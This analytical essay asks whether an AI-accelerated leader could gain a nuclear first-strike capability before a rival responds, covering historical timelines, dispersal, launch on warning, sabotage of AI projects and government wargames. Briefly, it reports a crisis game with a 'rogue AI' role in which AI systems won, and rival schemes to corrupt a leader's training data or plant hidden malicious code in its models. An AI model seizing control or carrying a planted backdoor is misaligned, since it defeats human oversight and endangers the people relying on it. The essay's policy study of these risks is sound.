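Polaris is closer to what a threatened rival would need, because it gave the United States a second-strike capability at sea. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the Navy planned to have its first submarine-launched missiles ready in 1963. After Sputnik, the Pentagon moved the date up to October 1960. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy's *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, which covers progress in December 1957, already gives the new date, so the decision took about three months.

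The Navy saved time by changing a submarine that was already under construction. It inserted a 130-foot section for 16 missiles into the hull, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet. The submarine was ready just under four years after the programme began in December 1956, instead of the six or seven years originally planned. A crash programme can save years, but this one still took three years from the shock to the first patrol, even though it had begun ten months before the shock.

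The Soviet navy's response is harder to time. Its early missile submarines had to sail past Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. American microphones on the seabed could detect them from hundreds of miles away, and quieter American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol.

During the 1970s, the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Soviet ships could protect them there, and the shallow water made the submarines harder to hear. Older submarines kept making the long voyage to get within range, and the Submarine Force Museum describes an American submarine that began trailing one in March 1978. Owen Coté's *The Third Battle* dates the American "happy time" in submarine hunting to 1960–1980 and "acoustic parity", when Soviet submarines had become about as quiet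 as American ones, to 1980–1990.

Whether the Soviets were late therefore depends on which response counts. New patrol areas came fairly soon, while quiet submarines took much longer. The new submarines were also likely a response not just to tracking but to more accurate American missiles that threatened Soviet silos, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985).

Avangard, a glider that rides on a missile and manoeuvres to avoid defences, is the slowest case in the table. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, traces it in *Avangard begins combat duty* (2019) to a Soviet project of the late 1980s, first flight-tested in February 1990. Russia revived the project in the early 2000s and later came close to cancelling it. Masao Dahlgren's *Russia Deploys Avangard Hypersonic Weapon* (2019) dates the start of development to 2004. In March 2018, President Putin justified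 Avangard and several other new weapons largely by the American withdrawal from the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, although the withdrawal did not start the programme. TASS (2019) reported that the first regiment went on duty on 27 December 2019.

The 17 years don't show how fast Russia could have reacted in an emergency. American defences could not have stopped its large arsenal at any time in that period, so it had no need to hurry. It still reacted early relative to the defences now planned, since Avangard entered service about 15 years before the planned second stage of Golden Dome.

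Four well-known cases cannot establish how long governments usually take to respond, but the differences in speed between them are understandable. Governments decided quickly after an atomic explosion and after the launch of Sputnik, a satellite that people could hear on the radio. They reacted slowly to threats that grew quietly or were not yet urgent. If the leading country improved its submarine-hunting software, its rival would not get such a conspicuous warning.

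A quick decision does not guarantee a quick response. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, the White House ordered a programme "on an urgent basis" to attack such targets. One result was a stealthy drone designed to follow launchers deep inside the Soviet Union, but the Cold War ended before it was ready. A system for retargeting American missiles more quickly did not enter service until the 1990s.

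### What a rival could do at once

Many protective measures don't require new weapons. The times in this table are rough estimates for a rival that already has missile submarines, mobile launchers and crews trained to use them.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert level, move launchers out of garrison, send more submarines to sea | Hours to days | It can look like preparation for an attack |
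| Reduce radio traffic, disconnect networks, move launchers more often | Days to weeks | Accidents and lost contact with the forces |
| Put up netting and build simple decoys | Weeks to months | Little, if the decoys are harmless |
| Adopt launch on warning or let lower-ranking officers order a launch | Weeks to months with existing equipment; otherwise years | War by mistake |
| Sabotage the leader's AI project | Weeks to months if spies and hackers already have access | Retaliation and war |
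| Build more warheads, silos and launchers | Years | Cost and an arms race |
| Design and build new submarines | A decade or more | Cost, and the new boats may be out of date |

Of the ways a rival could respond, only building new forces has to take years. In October 1962, the US Air Force began dispersing its bombers to civilian airfields six days after President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The order took only hours to carry out because the Air Force had planned for it.

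A state that has not prepared cannot react quickly. In 1960, Marshall described Soviet bombers as "sitting ducks" because crews would need six to eight hours just to load them. Later in the decade, Soviet nuclear forces could launch within minutes during a crisis, but only after years of changes to missiles and procedures.

The quick measures work best against capabilities that the leader could acquire quickly. Better analysis might show the leader where a launcher was in the morning, but the rival could move it by the afternoon. Cutting radio traffic would give the software less to analyse. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy added that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and that Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate close to home, where their own sensors can help protect them.

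Long and Green think the 1991 Gulf War makes hiding mobile launchers look easier than it is. Supporters of mobile launchers often cite the war because American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. But the United States had hardly studied the launchers' hiding places beforehand. Iraqi crews avoided radio by using landlines and couriers, which would be too slow for most nuclear forces. An attacker with nuclear missiles can also destroy a launcher without knowing exactly where it is.

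A rival with mobile nuclear launchers could not simply turn off its radios, because each launcher has to coordinate with the command vehicle, fuel tanker and guards that travel with it. During the Cold War, the United States learned the habits of Soviet launchers by listening to their radio messages over a long period. An AI system could search years of old recordings for similar patterns, so a rival that changed only its radio habits might still be predictable. It would also have to change its routes and hiding places.

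None of these measures would defeat tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, so the rival would need more missiles, different missiles or a way to destroy satellites. But the leader would also need years to deploy the interceptors. The worst case for the rival is a capability that appears quickly and leaves no trace, because the rival could protect itself within days but would not know that it had to.

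A rival could not stay on high alert indefinitely, because crews get tired, trucks break down and submarines have to return to port for maintenance. It could keep a larger share of its launchers and submarines away from their bases all the time, but it would have to pay for more crews and repairs and keep nuclear weapons on the road in peacetime.

### Launch on warning

A rival that doubted whether its missiles could survive an attack might adopt launch on warning. Under this policy, satellites detect the heat of the attacker's rocket engines, and radars confirm that missiles are on their way. Officers tell the country's leaders, who decide whether to retaliate. The order then has to reach the crews in time for them to launch before the incoming missiles land.

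Suppose detection and confirmation take three minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes five. If the attacking warheads take 30 minutes to arrive, leaders have 22 minutes to decide. Pimpale notes that missiles from a submarine can fly a low, fast path and cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. Under the same assumptions, leaders would then have two minutes to decide.

The policy mostly protects missiles in silos, which have the fastest reaction time and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. It also makes software for finding hidden launchers less useful, because the silo missiles alone could retaliate. A state that already has warning satellites, radars and fast communications could adopt the policy through new orders and training, but a state without them would have to build them first.

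The obvious danger is a false alarm. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to signal that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had some time to think, and thought it odd that an attack would begin with only five missiles. A policy that leaves two minutes for a decision gives people much less chance to catch such an error.

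AI could make warnings less reliable too. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system completely, but AI could find flaws that let them confuse it, delay it or make its operators doubt what they see. A rival that knew this might distrust a real warning or treat a technical fault as the start of an attack.

Other quick measures have similar drawbacks. As Winter-Levy pointed out, launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and forces that send fewer signals are harder to control. If commanders in the field can launch without an order from the capital, an attack on the capital no longer prevents retaliation, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. Long and Green found governments reluctant to give up this control even under severe threat, and knew of no evidence that Pakistan had done so, despite its fear of a much larger neighbour.

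A rival can react much faster if it accepts a higher risk of accidental war. Whether it would do so depends on how much it fears the leader. The leader would share the risk, because a mistaken launch would target its cities.

### Sabotaging the leader's AI

The rival could try to slow the leader down instead of protecting its own weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to another state's bid for superintelligence by sabotaging its AI project to stop it from yielding a decisive advantage. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

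In their account, the rival begins by spying on the project. Insiders or hackers then quietly sabotage the training of new models, for instance by corrupting the data. If that isn't enough, the rival launches cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, which the leader is bound to notice. Missile strikes on data centres come next, followed by a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so engineers might not recognise sabotage. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against the fastest missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long, and the rival could sabotage the site before it was finished.

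Even a short delay could matter. In the invented example where the leader is ready after 18 months and the rival after 24, sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would close the window, even if the rival prepared no faster.

How soon sabotage could work depends on preparation. A hacker who already has access to a data centre may need only days, while the attack on Iran's centrifuges reportedly took years to plan and carry out. Pimpale argues that the rival would also have to act before the leader finished training the AI systems that give it its advantage.

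Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives his own estimate for each. The second and third assume that the earlier claims are true:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence.
- In that case, there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months.
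- If both of these hold, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that the whole process slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes such a delay, so his estimates imply a 42 per cent chance (70 per cent times 60 per cent) that Chinese attacks cause one, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 42 per cent figure is more relevant to the race between the leader and the rival, because a delay gives the rival time even if the leader then carries on. All these numbers are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has the data to calculate them.

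Critics of preventive sabotage doubt that anyone could say when to begin it. An AI project grows gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a single, unmistakable event. The United States could keep adding chips and training slightly larger models without taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result. China could also begin with small attacks to show that it was serious, and leave time to negotiate before larger ones.

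This reply works better for a slow buildup than for a fast one. Sending a warning, waiting for an answer and sending a stronger warning takes time. China could do this several times during an acceleration that lasted a year and a half. If the important part of the acceleration lasted only ten weeks, China might have to choose between a large attack and no attack at all.

The other main objection is that sabotage could cause the war it was meant to prevent. Cyberattacks between great powers are already common, but China would have good reason to expect fierce retaliation for missile strikes on American soil. Data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on an AI project could look like the start of a much larger attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently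 harmless research. It adds that a government might risk war anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

The United States might also refuse to stop. It could spread training over many sites or move it underground, although both would take time and money. China might get some of the same effect by claiming to have hidden malicious code in American models. Even if the claim were false, American commanders who could not rule it out would hesitate to use those models to plan a first strike.

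Preventive sabotage is therefore a credible response, but the forms a rival is most likely to use are the least certain to work. Hidden cyberattacks might delay the leader by weeks or months. Destroying its largest data centres would probably delay it much longer, but few governments would attempt that against a nuclear power unless they thought their survival was at stake. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to try, because it has little hope of catching up in AI.

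### Reacting before there is proof

A rival could start planning its response before it notices a buildup, which is the starting point used so far. The argument that AI could disarm a nuclear power has been public for years. Aschenbrenner published his version in 2024, and in the same year a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop human-level AI. Military planners in Moscow and Beijing can read both and consider how to survive an intelligence explosion before one begins.

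A rival can change the result of the race by starting early, without waiting for proof. In the example with 18 and 24 months, suppose the rival begins its 24 months of preparation one year before AI progress accelerates. Its response is then ready 12 months into the acceleration, six months before the leader has anything to use, even though the rival makes decisions and builds weapons no faster than before.

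The rival could prepare without knowing which threat it would face. Decoys, separate communication networks, unpredictable routes and more submarines at sea would make many kinds of attack harder, including some that nobody has thought of yet. If governments react as early as Pimpale expects, a leader that counted on surprise would face a rival that had spent years making its forces harder to attack.

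Officials may still dismiss the idea that superintelligence is coming, and those who believe it may not get the money to act. Cheap precautions are the most likely to go ahead, because armed forces can adopt them without convincing everyone.

But a rival that acts on fear alone may be mistaken. The leader might have no way to disarm its rival and no plan to try, but it could not easily prove this. Inspectors who can count missiles still cannot show that a government has no secret software for finding submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres and report only whether a project broke the agreed rules, which would protect the owner's secrets. That might reassure the rival about new models, but not about how the leader was using the ones it already had.

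Each side's precautions could then frighten the other. If the rival disperses its launchers and adopts launch on warning, the leader may think it is preparing to attack and raise its own alert level, which the rival may take as confirmation of its fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Such a misunderstanding would be particularly dangerous during a dispute over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Delaney adds that if the two countries were already fighting over the island, attacks on American data centres would seem much less extreme.

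Governments that fear a rival's weapons programme do not always attack it. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Waiting was easier then because China's first few weapons could not threaten American nuclear forces. A rival that expected to lose its whole deterrent within a year would have less reason to wait.

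Pimpale doubts that a treaty could solve this, because the leading country has no reason to accept limits that benefit only its rival. But the leading country would benefit too if the treaty persuaded its rival not to set its missiles to launch within two minutes of a warning. It might give up part of its lead to avoid losing several cities to a launch caused by a false alarm.

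## Would the leader's own government be just as slow?

Whatever slows a rival's government could also slow the leader's. Before the leader can use a new capability, its armed forces have to test it, train people and write doctrine (the agreed rules for fighting with it). Its politicians then have to trust it and authorise its use. This is the symmetry objection to the argument about decision loops. If the objection is right, an intelligence explosion might give the leader a capability that its own government is not ready to use.

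### Would a president believe it?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani raised the objection on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy argued that technology might change overnight, but states rarely adopt it that fast, and they would be especially careful with a disarming strike. Planners would have to rehearse thousands of steps with no room for error, without frightening the rival into attacking first. He said nobody can know how long the delay would be, because states and leaders differ so much.

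Lalwani asked listeners to imagine an official telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, because the official would have to be equally certain that the system had identified every decoy. A president who did believe it would still have to decide whether to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

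A statistical rule of thumb indicates how much evidence such a claim needs. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that it fails less than once in a hundred attempts therefore takes about 300 flawless tests. Nobody can run even one full trial of a disarming strike, but the leader could check parts of the claim, for example by asking the system where a launcher will appear next and then looking at satellite images. Months of such checks could build real confidence, but they would mostly cover launchers that other sources can also find, and a president would worry most about the launchers those sources miss.

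Threatening to strike takes less certainty than striking, but the rival has to believe the claim too. The leader could show it proof, such as a list of last week's submarine positions. The rival would then know that its patrols were no longer safe and that it should change them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own. Winter-Levy wrote that American leaders held back because they did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and because they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. A government with an AI-designed weapon might hesitate for the same reasons.

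The case is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, because American leaders never had a splendid first strike to turn down. In 1947 they had about a dozen atomic bombs and roughly 30 bombers that could carry them, and a large team needed about two days to assemble each bomb. The Soviet army could have responded by advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so an attack could only have delayed their development. Leaders who reject a long, uncertain war might accept a short one with few losses if their advisers offered it.

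They also misjudged how long they had. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought the Soviets would most likely get their first bomb in mid-1953. A government that expects four more years of monopoly has little reason to act now. The leader in an intelligence explosion might expect its advantage to last only months, and so feel much more pressure to act.

The atomic monopoly is better evidence of how slowly a government can work out what to do with a new weapon. The first general American policy on atomic warfare, NSC-30, dates from September 1948, 37 months after Hiroshima. It required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons but did not specify when a president would order their use. Nobody in Washington doubted that the bomb worked. The first Modern War Institute essay points out that its effect was instant and visible to everyone, while even a powerful AI might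 change little overnight. With AI, officials could spend months arguing about whether the leader had an advantage at all.

### How quickly do officials take up AI?

For their February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, including former White House and Pentagon officials, the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and retired generals. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, thought AI's effect on the armed forces would depend less on the technology than on how they absorbed it. He compared their position to being unable to eat a feast because "your jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but suffered from a "visceral belief gap". Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it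 cannot add four-digit numbers.

Pruet and colleagues think this uncertainty leads to inaction, because expensive changes look premature while the experts disagree. In their view, it hardly matters whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten, since both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

Most of the interviewees know from experience how hard it is to change a large organisation, but we can't tell from their remarks how many months that would take. OpenAI, which chose the interviewees, sells AI to governments and so has an interest in faster adoption.

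One of the paper's examples, the switch to quantum-safe encryption, comes with dates. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could break common kinds of encryption. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving US federal systems to safer encryption, and the government issued its first replacement standards in August 2024. On that schedule, the move would be finished about 11 years after the first standards were ready. The threat seemed distant for most of the period since 1994, so the example shows the government's ordinary pace, not how fast it could act in an emergency.

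The evidence on how quickly the US federal government is adopting AI is mixed. Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (April 2025) warned that the government was falling behind the private sector, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond well to dangers from AI. A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. The Brookings report drew on agencies' own lists of AI uses, federal jobs data and interviews with government technologists.

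There is less public evidence about the armed forces. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, so obtaining software may not be the main delay. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an Army cyber warfare exercise that May, from which General Eubank of Army Cyber Command drew a list of 19 things to work on. He said "none of them are a product". They concerned people, procedures and organisation, above all how much risk the Army should accept when it uses AI agents.

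Figures for a whole government may overstate the delay for a single military use. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through a country. But the leader can use AI to find submarines without spreading it through every army office. It needs one system, the right data, a few hundred people with clearances, and commanders who will act on the results. A small, secret group could have all of this before the rest of the government has adopted AI.

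A frightened government might also move faster than usual. Vaintrob considers the possibility that the federal government rushes to adopt advanced AI after a crisis or a sudden change of priorities. This would shorten the leader's timeline, but officials would then rely on barely checked systems for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Playing at governments

Several organisations have run games in which people play governments facing rapid AI progress. RAND's Infinite Potential games are among the most extensive. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, ranging from a surprise in cyberspace to a robot insurgency. The players, who included policymakers, technologists and industry leaders, spent more than 1,400 hours on them. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players.

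In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the six times they ran the scenario closest to an AI-driven military race. The players are senior officials who advise the American president. They first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for the government's support.

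The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

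Belief in a decisive advantage might therefore speed up the leader's government, or at least make its advisers want to hurry. But a game leaves out most of what slows a government down. The organisers tell the players what has happened, so nobody has to notice it, and staff present a choice of responses. After making a recommendation, the players do not have to find the money, change a contract or train a crew. RAND's exercises, whose aim Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness", can show what officials would argue about, but not how long the argument would last.

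Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, concluded from four runs of the scenario that a government needs its capabilities and plans in place before such a crisis begins. If the leader's government has none, it loses time developing them during the crisis, just as an unprepared rival would.

The leader's government may also have other emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reported on 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, about AGI's effects on the economy and society. The main message was that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers. The leader would probably feel these effects first, since it would have the most capable AI. Its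 cabinet might be dealing with mass unemployment while deciding what to do about a rival's submarines.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs longer games with a wider range of roles. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon game with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff, a rogue AI, and a single representative for everyone working on AI safety. The players explore what might happen if AI develops as quickly as it does in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises to write *AI 2027*, so its depiction of hurried officials is not independent evidence that governments would behave as they do in the games.

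The results also depend on how competent the organisers assume each government to be. In one of these games, an American government that understood the danger unusually well negotiated a pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had that understanding instead, and the AI systems won easily.

A minister who agrees to something in an afternoon's exercise has not had to defend it to a parliament, an ally or a general. Playing for longer helps a little. Intelligence Rising, a board game about an AI race between governments and companies, usually takes four to five hours, and one of its creators told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that attempts at a much shorter version had not worked. Real officials can also make the arguments more lifelike. In the July 2026 exercise behind CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees played Washington against an AI agent trained on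 Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time took cabinet roles. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 officials, analysts and other experts taking part.

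### Nineteen days in June

The US government moved quickly in 2026 when it only had to give an order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

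The Commerce Department already had the legal power it used, and it had to deal with only one company, which could comply by cutting off access to its models, without manufacturing anything. The dates show only how fast a government can carry out a decision, because they leave out however long officials had discussed the matter beforehand.

Making a lasting policy took longer. In the same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So a model could become unavailable in June under rules that outsiders still could not read in the autumn. A buildup would need many of these slower decisions, about who may see the AI's results, who checks them and which commander acts on them.

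A government's quickest power over AI is the power to stop it. This makes the June order a poor example of executive speed helping the leader, because an order to withdraw or pause a model can lengthen the leader's timeline. Some writers want governments to use this power much more. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

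### How the leader could save time

The symmetry objection is weaker at the research stage, because companies can do AI research without waiting for the government. Pruet and colleagues put US private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, and the largest American cloud companies spent several times that on AI computing in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's attempts to use the systems that are already speeding up OpenBrain's research.

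The delay between the company and the armed forces remains. The company cannot search secret recordings of submarines until the government gives it access, and the government cannot plan around an AI system it does not know about. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring one part of this delay, the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available, but nobody has published a figure for it.

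The leader's government also has to notice the intelligence explosion and believe in it, even though it is happening in its own country. This is easier for the leader's government than for the rival, because it can send its own experts into the company and the company may want to tell it. In RAND's game, though, the players could not tell whether the company's announcement was true.

Another reply is that the leader can plan while the research is still going on. The strongest example is the American atomic bomb. The Army Air Forces set up a special bomber unit in December 1944, and a committee began choosing targets the following spring, before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima 21 days later, on 6 August. The Hiroshima bomb used a different design from the one tested in July, and that design had never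 been exploded. So a government can approve a new weapon within weeks, even without a full test, if it has made its plans and is willing to take the risk.

But the United States was already at war, and Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the Hiroshima bomb had failed, the Americans would have lost a bomb and some surprise, whereas a leader whose disarming strike failed could lose its cities.

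In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND recommended to the US Senate that the government work out in advance what it would do if, for instance, China pulled ahead in AI (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). This could save months later, but a government can prepare only for what it expects. If automated researchers discovered a way of finding submarines that the navy had not anticipated, the navy could not start writing doctrine for it until after the discovery.

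Officials could also have AI draft doctrine, compare thousands of war plans and prepare answers to objections generals might raise, which would shorten the part of the delay that comes from staff work. After the May exercise, Army Cyber Command was considering whether AI agents might have to make some high-stakes decisions themselves, because cyberattacks could move too fast for people.

Letting AI decide on a nuclear strike would be a far larger step. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Washington and Beijing have both promised more than once to keep tight human control over nuclear decisions. Delegating the decision also would not solve the problem of trust, because a president who doubts the AI's map of Chinese missiles is unlikely to be reassured when the same AI recommends attacking them.

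The rival could delegate too, and might have less to lose by doing so. In 2022, North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. An automatic response saves the rival the minutes it would spend deciding and gives the leader another reason to hesitate.

### Near certainty against a few surviving weapons

The two governments also need different amounts of confidence. An attacker needs to be almost certain of success, while a defender needs only to preserve enough weapons, or enough doubt about them, to make the attack a bad bet. A simple calculation shows how lopsided this is. Let G be what the leader expects to gain from a successful disarming strike, L what it would lose if enough weapons survived to retaliate, and p the chance of success. The strike is worth the risk on average only if:

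**p > L ÷ (L + G)**

If failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the chance of success, p, must be above 99 per cent for a strike to be worth it. Suppose the leader's analysts estimate it at 99.5 per cent. If the rival then puts out new decoys, which may be only plywood, and their estimate falls by a point and a half to 98 per cent, the strike is no longer worth it.

No president would decide on a nuclear war with this formula. It also leaves out what the leader expects to lose by waiting. If W is that cost, in the same units, the condition becomes:

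**p > (L − W) ÷ (L + G)**

With L at 100, G at 1 and W at 50, a leader would accept roughly even odds. A government convinced that its rival was about to overtake and then dominate it might therefore strike on evidence that a calmer government would reject. Winter-Levy thinks leaders are more likely to be cautious, because they know what nuclear war looks like but find it much harder to picture life in a world where another state has won the AI race. If so, they will tend to set W low and wait for better evidence, which takes time.

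### When equal delays cancel out

In the invented example used earlier, the leader needs six months for research, 12 for building and testing, and three to decide, so it can act after 21 months. The rival's response works after 24. If both governments take four months longer to decide, the totals become 25 and 28, and the leader is still three months ahead. The general slowness of governments therefore does not refute the argument about decision loops, because the gap stays the same as long as delays add the same time to both totals.

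The two governments' delays do not cancel out if the rival has already made its decision. Suppose it ordered its decoys and extra patrols before the acceleration began, or gave its commanders standing permission to disperse their launchers. Four months of argument in its capital would then change little, because the measures would go ahead anyway. The leader's own four-month delay would still make it ready after 25 months instead of 21, and the rival's response would have been working since month 24.

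Delay also harms some of the leader's capabilities more than it harms the rival's defences. A map of launchers goes out of date when the launchers move, and a routine software update can fix a flaw that the leader's hackers planned to use. If the president asks for another three months of checks, some of the earlier checks may need repeating. The rival's decoys, however, usually work just as well if they arrive three months late, provided the leader has not attacked in the meantime.

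Even if both governments were equally slow to act, the leader would benefit if the rival lost time mainly by noticing the acceleration late. The leader's government can learn of an acceleration from its own companies months before foreign spies understand it, and it can use those months to plan. This advantage is larger for secret software than for a missile shield, which the rival can watch the leader build.

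## Under which assumptions would the leader finish first?

If the leader learns of a sharp acceleration in AI research a few months before foreign spies do, that head start could decide a one-year contest but would matter much less in a four-year one. The table below compares three buildups of different lengths, in months from the start of the acceleration. The figures are illustrative round numbers, roughly in line with the evidence on each stage, and nobody has measured most of them.

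| What the leader builds | Leader can act | Rival's quick measures work | Rival's new forces work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike force and missile shield, conventional construction | 6 research + 36 building and testing + 6 decision = **48** | 12 noticing + 6 decision + 3 dispersal = **21** | 12 noticing + 6 decision + 36 building = **54** |
| Strike force and missile shield, automated factories | 6 + 12 + 6 = **24** | **21** | **54** |
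| Software only | 6 + 6 + 3 = **15** | 12 + 6 + 1 = **19**, or **10** if it notices after 3 months | Too late to matter |

The 36 months for conventional construction fall within Pimpale's range of two to five years for a disarming capability. Automated factories would have to do the same work three times as fast, which no country has ever done. For the rival, six months is a little longer than Truman took to decide on the hydrogen bomb, and 36 months is about how long the Polaris submarines took after Sputnik. Dispersal takes three months in the hardware cases because it includes decoys and netting. Against software, one month may be enough for crews to cut their radio traffic and change their routes.

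With conventional construction, the leader is ready six months before the rival's new forces are. But the rival dispersed its existing forces 27 months earlier, so which side finishes first depends on whether dispersal is an adequate response.

With automated factories, the leader finishes 30 months ahead of the rival's new forces but still three months behind the dispersal. That three-month gap is well within the error of these guesses, so the leader and the dispersal are practically tied.

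With software only, the leader finishes four months ahead if the rival takes a year to notice, ties if the rival takes eight months, and finishes five months behind if the rival takes three. A rival that notices only at month 12 also loses its chance to sabotage the research, because the leader has finished building and testing by then.

### When finishing first gives the leader nothing

Finishing before the rival's new forces are ready matters only if quicker measures, such as dispersing its missiles, have not already preserved the rival's ability to retaliate. Suppose the rival has 100 missiles, and the leader's defences stop nine out of ten that survive a first strike. If the missiles are at their bases and the strike destroys 95, five survive, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If the rival has dispersed them and the strike destroys only 60, 40 survive,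 and on average about four get through, each of which could carry several warheads.

Being 30 months ahead of the new forces helps the leader only if it can also find most of the dispersed missiles, has a better shield, or is willing to risk losing four cities. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a state could also get around the shield by delivering nuclear weapons with a stealth bomber or coastal torpedo, or by smuggling them into the country in advance.

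### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows who is ready first, and by how many months, when one assumption changes. The software column uses the rival that takes a year to notice.

| What changes | Conventional, against quick measures | Conventional, against new forces | Automated, against quick measures | Automated, against new forces | Software, against quick measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
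| Nothing | Rival, 27 | Leader, 6 | Rival, 3 | Leader, 30 | Leader, 4 |
| Leader takes 24 months to decide | Rival, 45 | Rival, 12 | Rival, 21 | Leader, 12 | Rival, 17 |
| Rival acts on suspicion from month 0 | Rival, 39 | Rival, 6 | Rival, 15 | Leader, 18 | Rival, 8 |
| Leader decides while it builds | Rival, 21 | Leader, 12 | Leader, 3 | Leader, 36 | Leader, 7 |
| Both governments decide during the stage before | Rival, 27 | Leader, 6 | Rival, 3 | Leader, 30 | Leader, 1 |

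The software case is the most fragile. The leader would no longer finish first if its own government took more than seven months to decide, and it would fall far behind if the debate lasted two years.

Acting on suspicion helps the rival in every column, but new forces built by automated factories would still arrive too late. To have them ready by month 24, the rival would have to start deciding 18 months before the acceleration begins and spend three years' worth of weapons money on a danger that does not exist yet.

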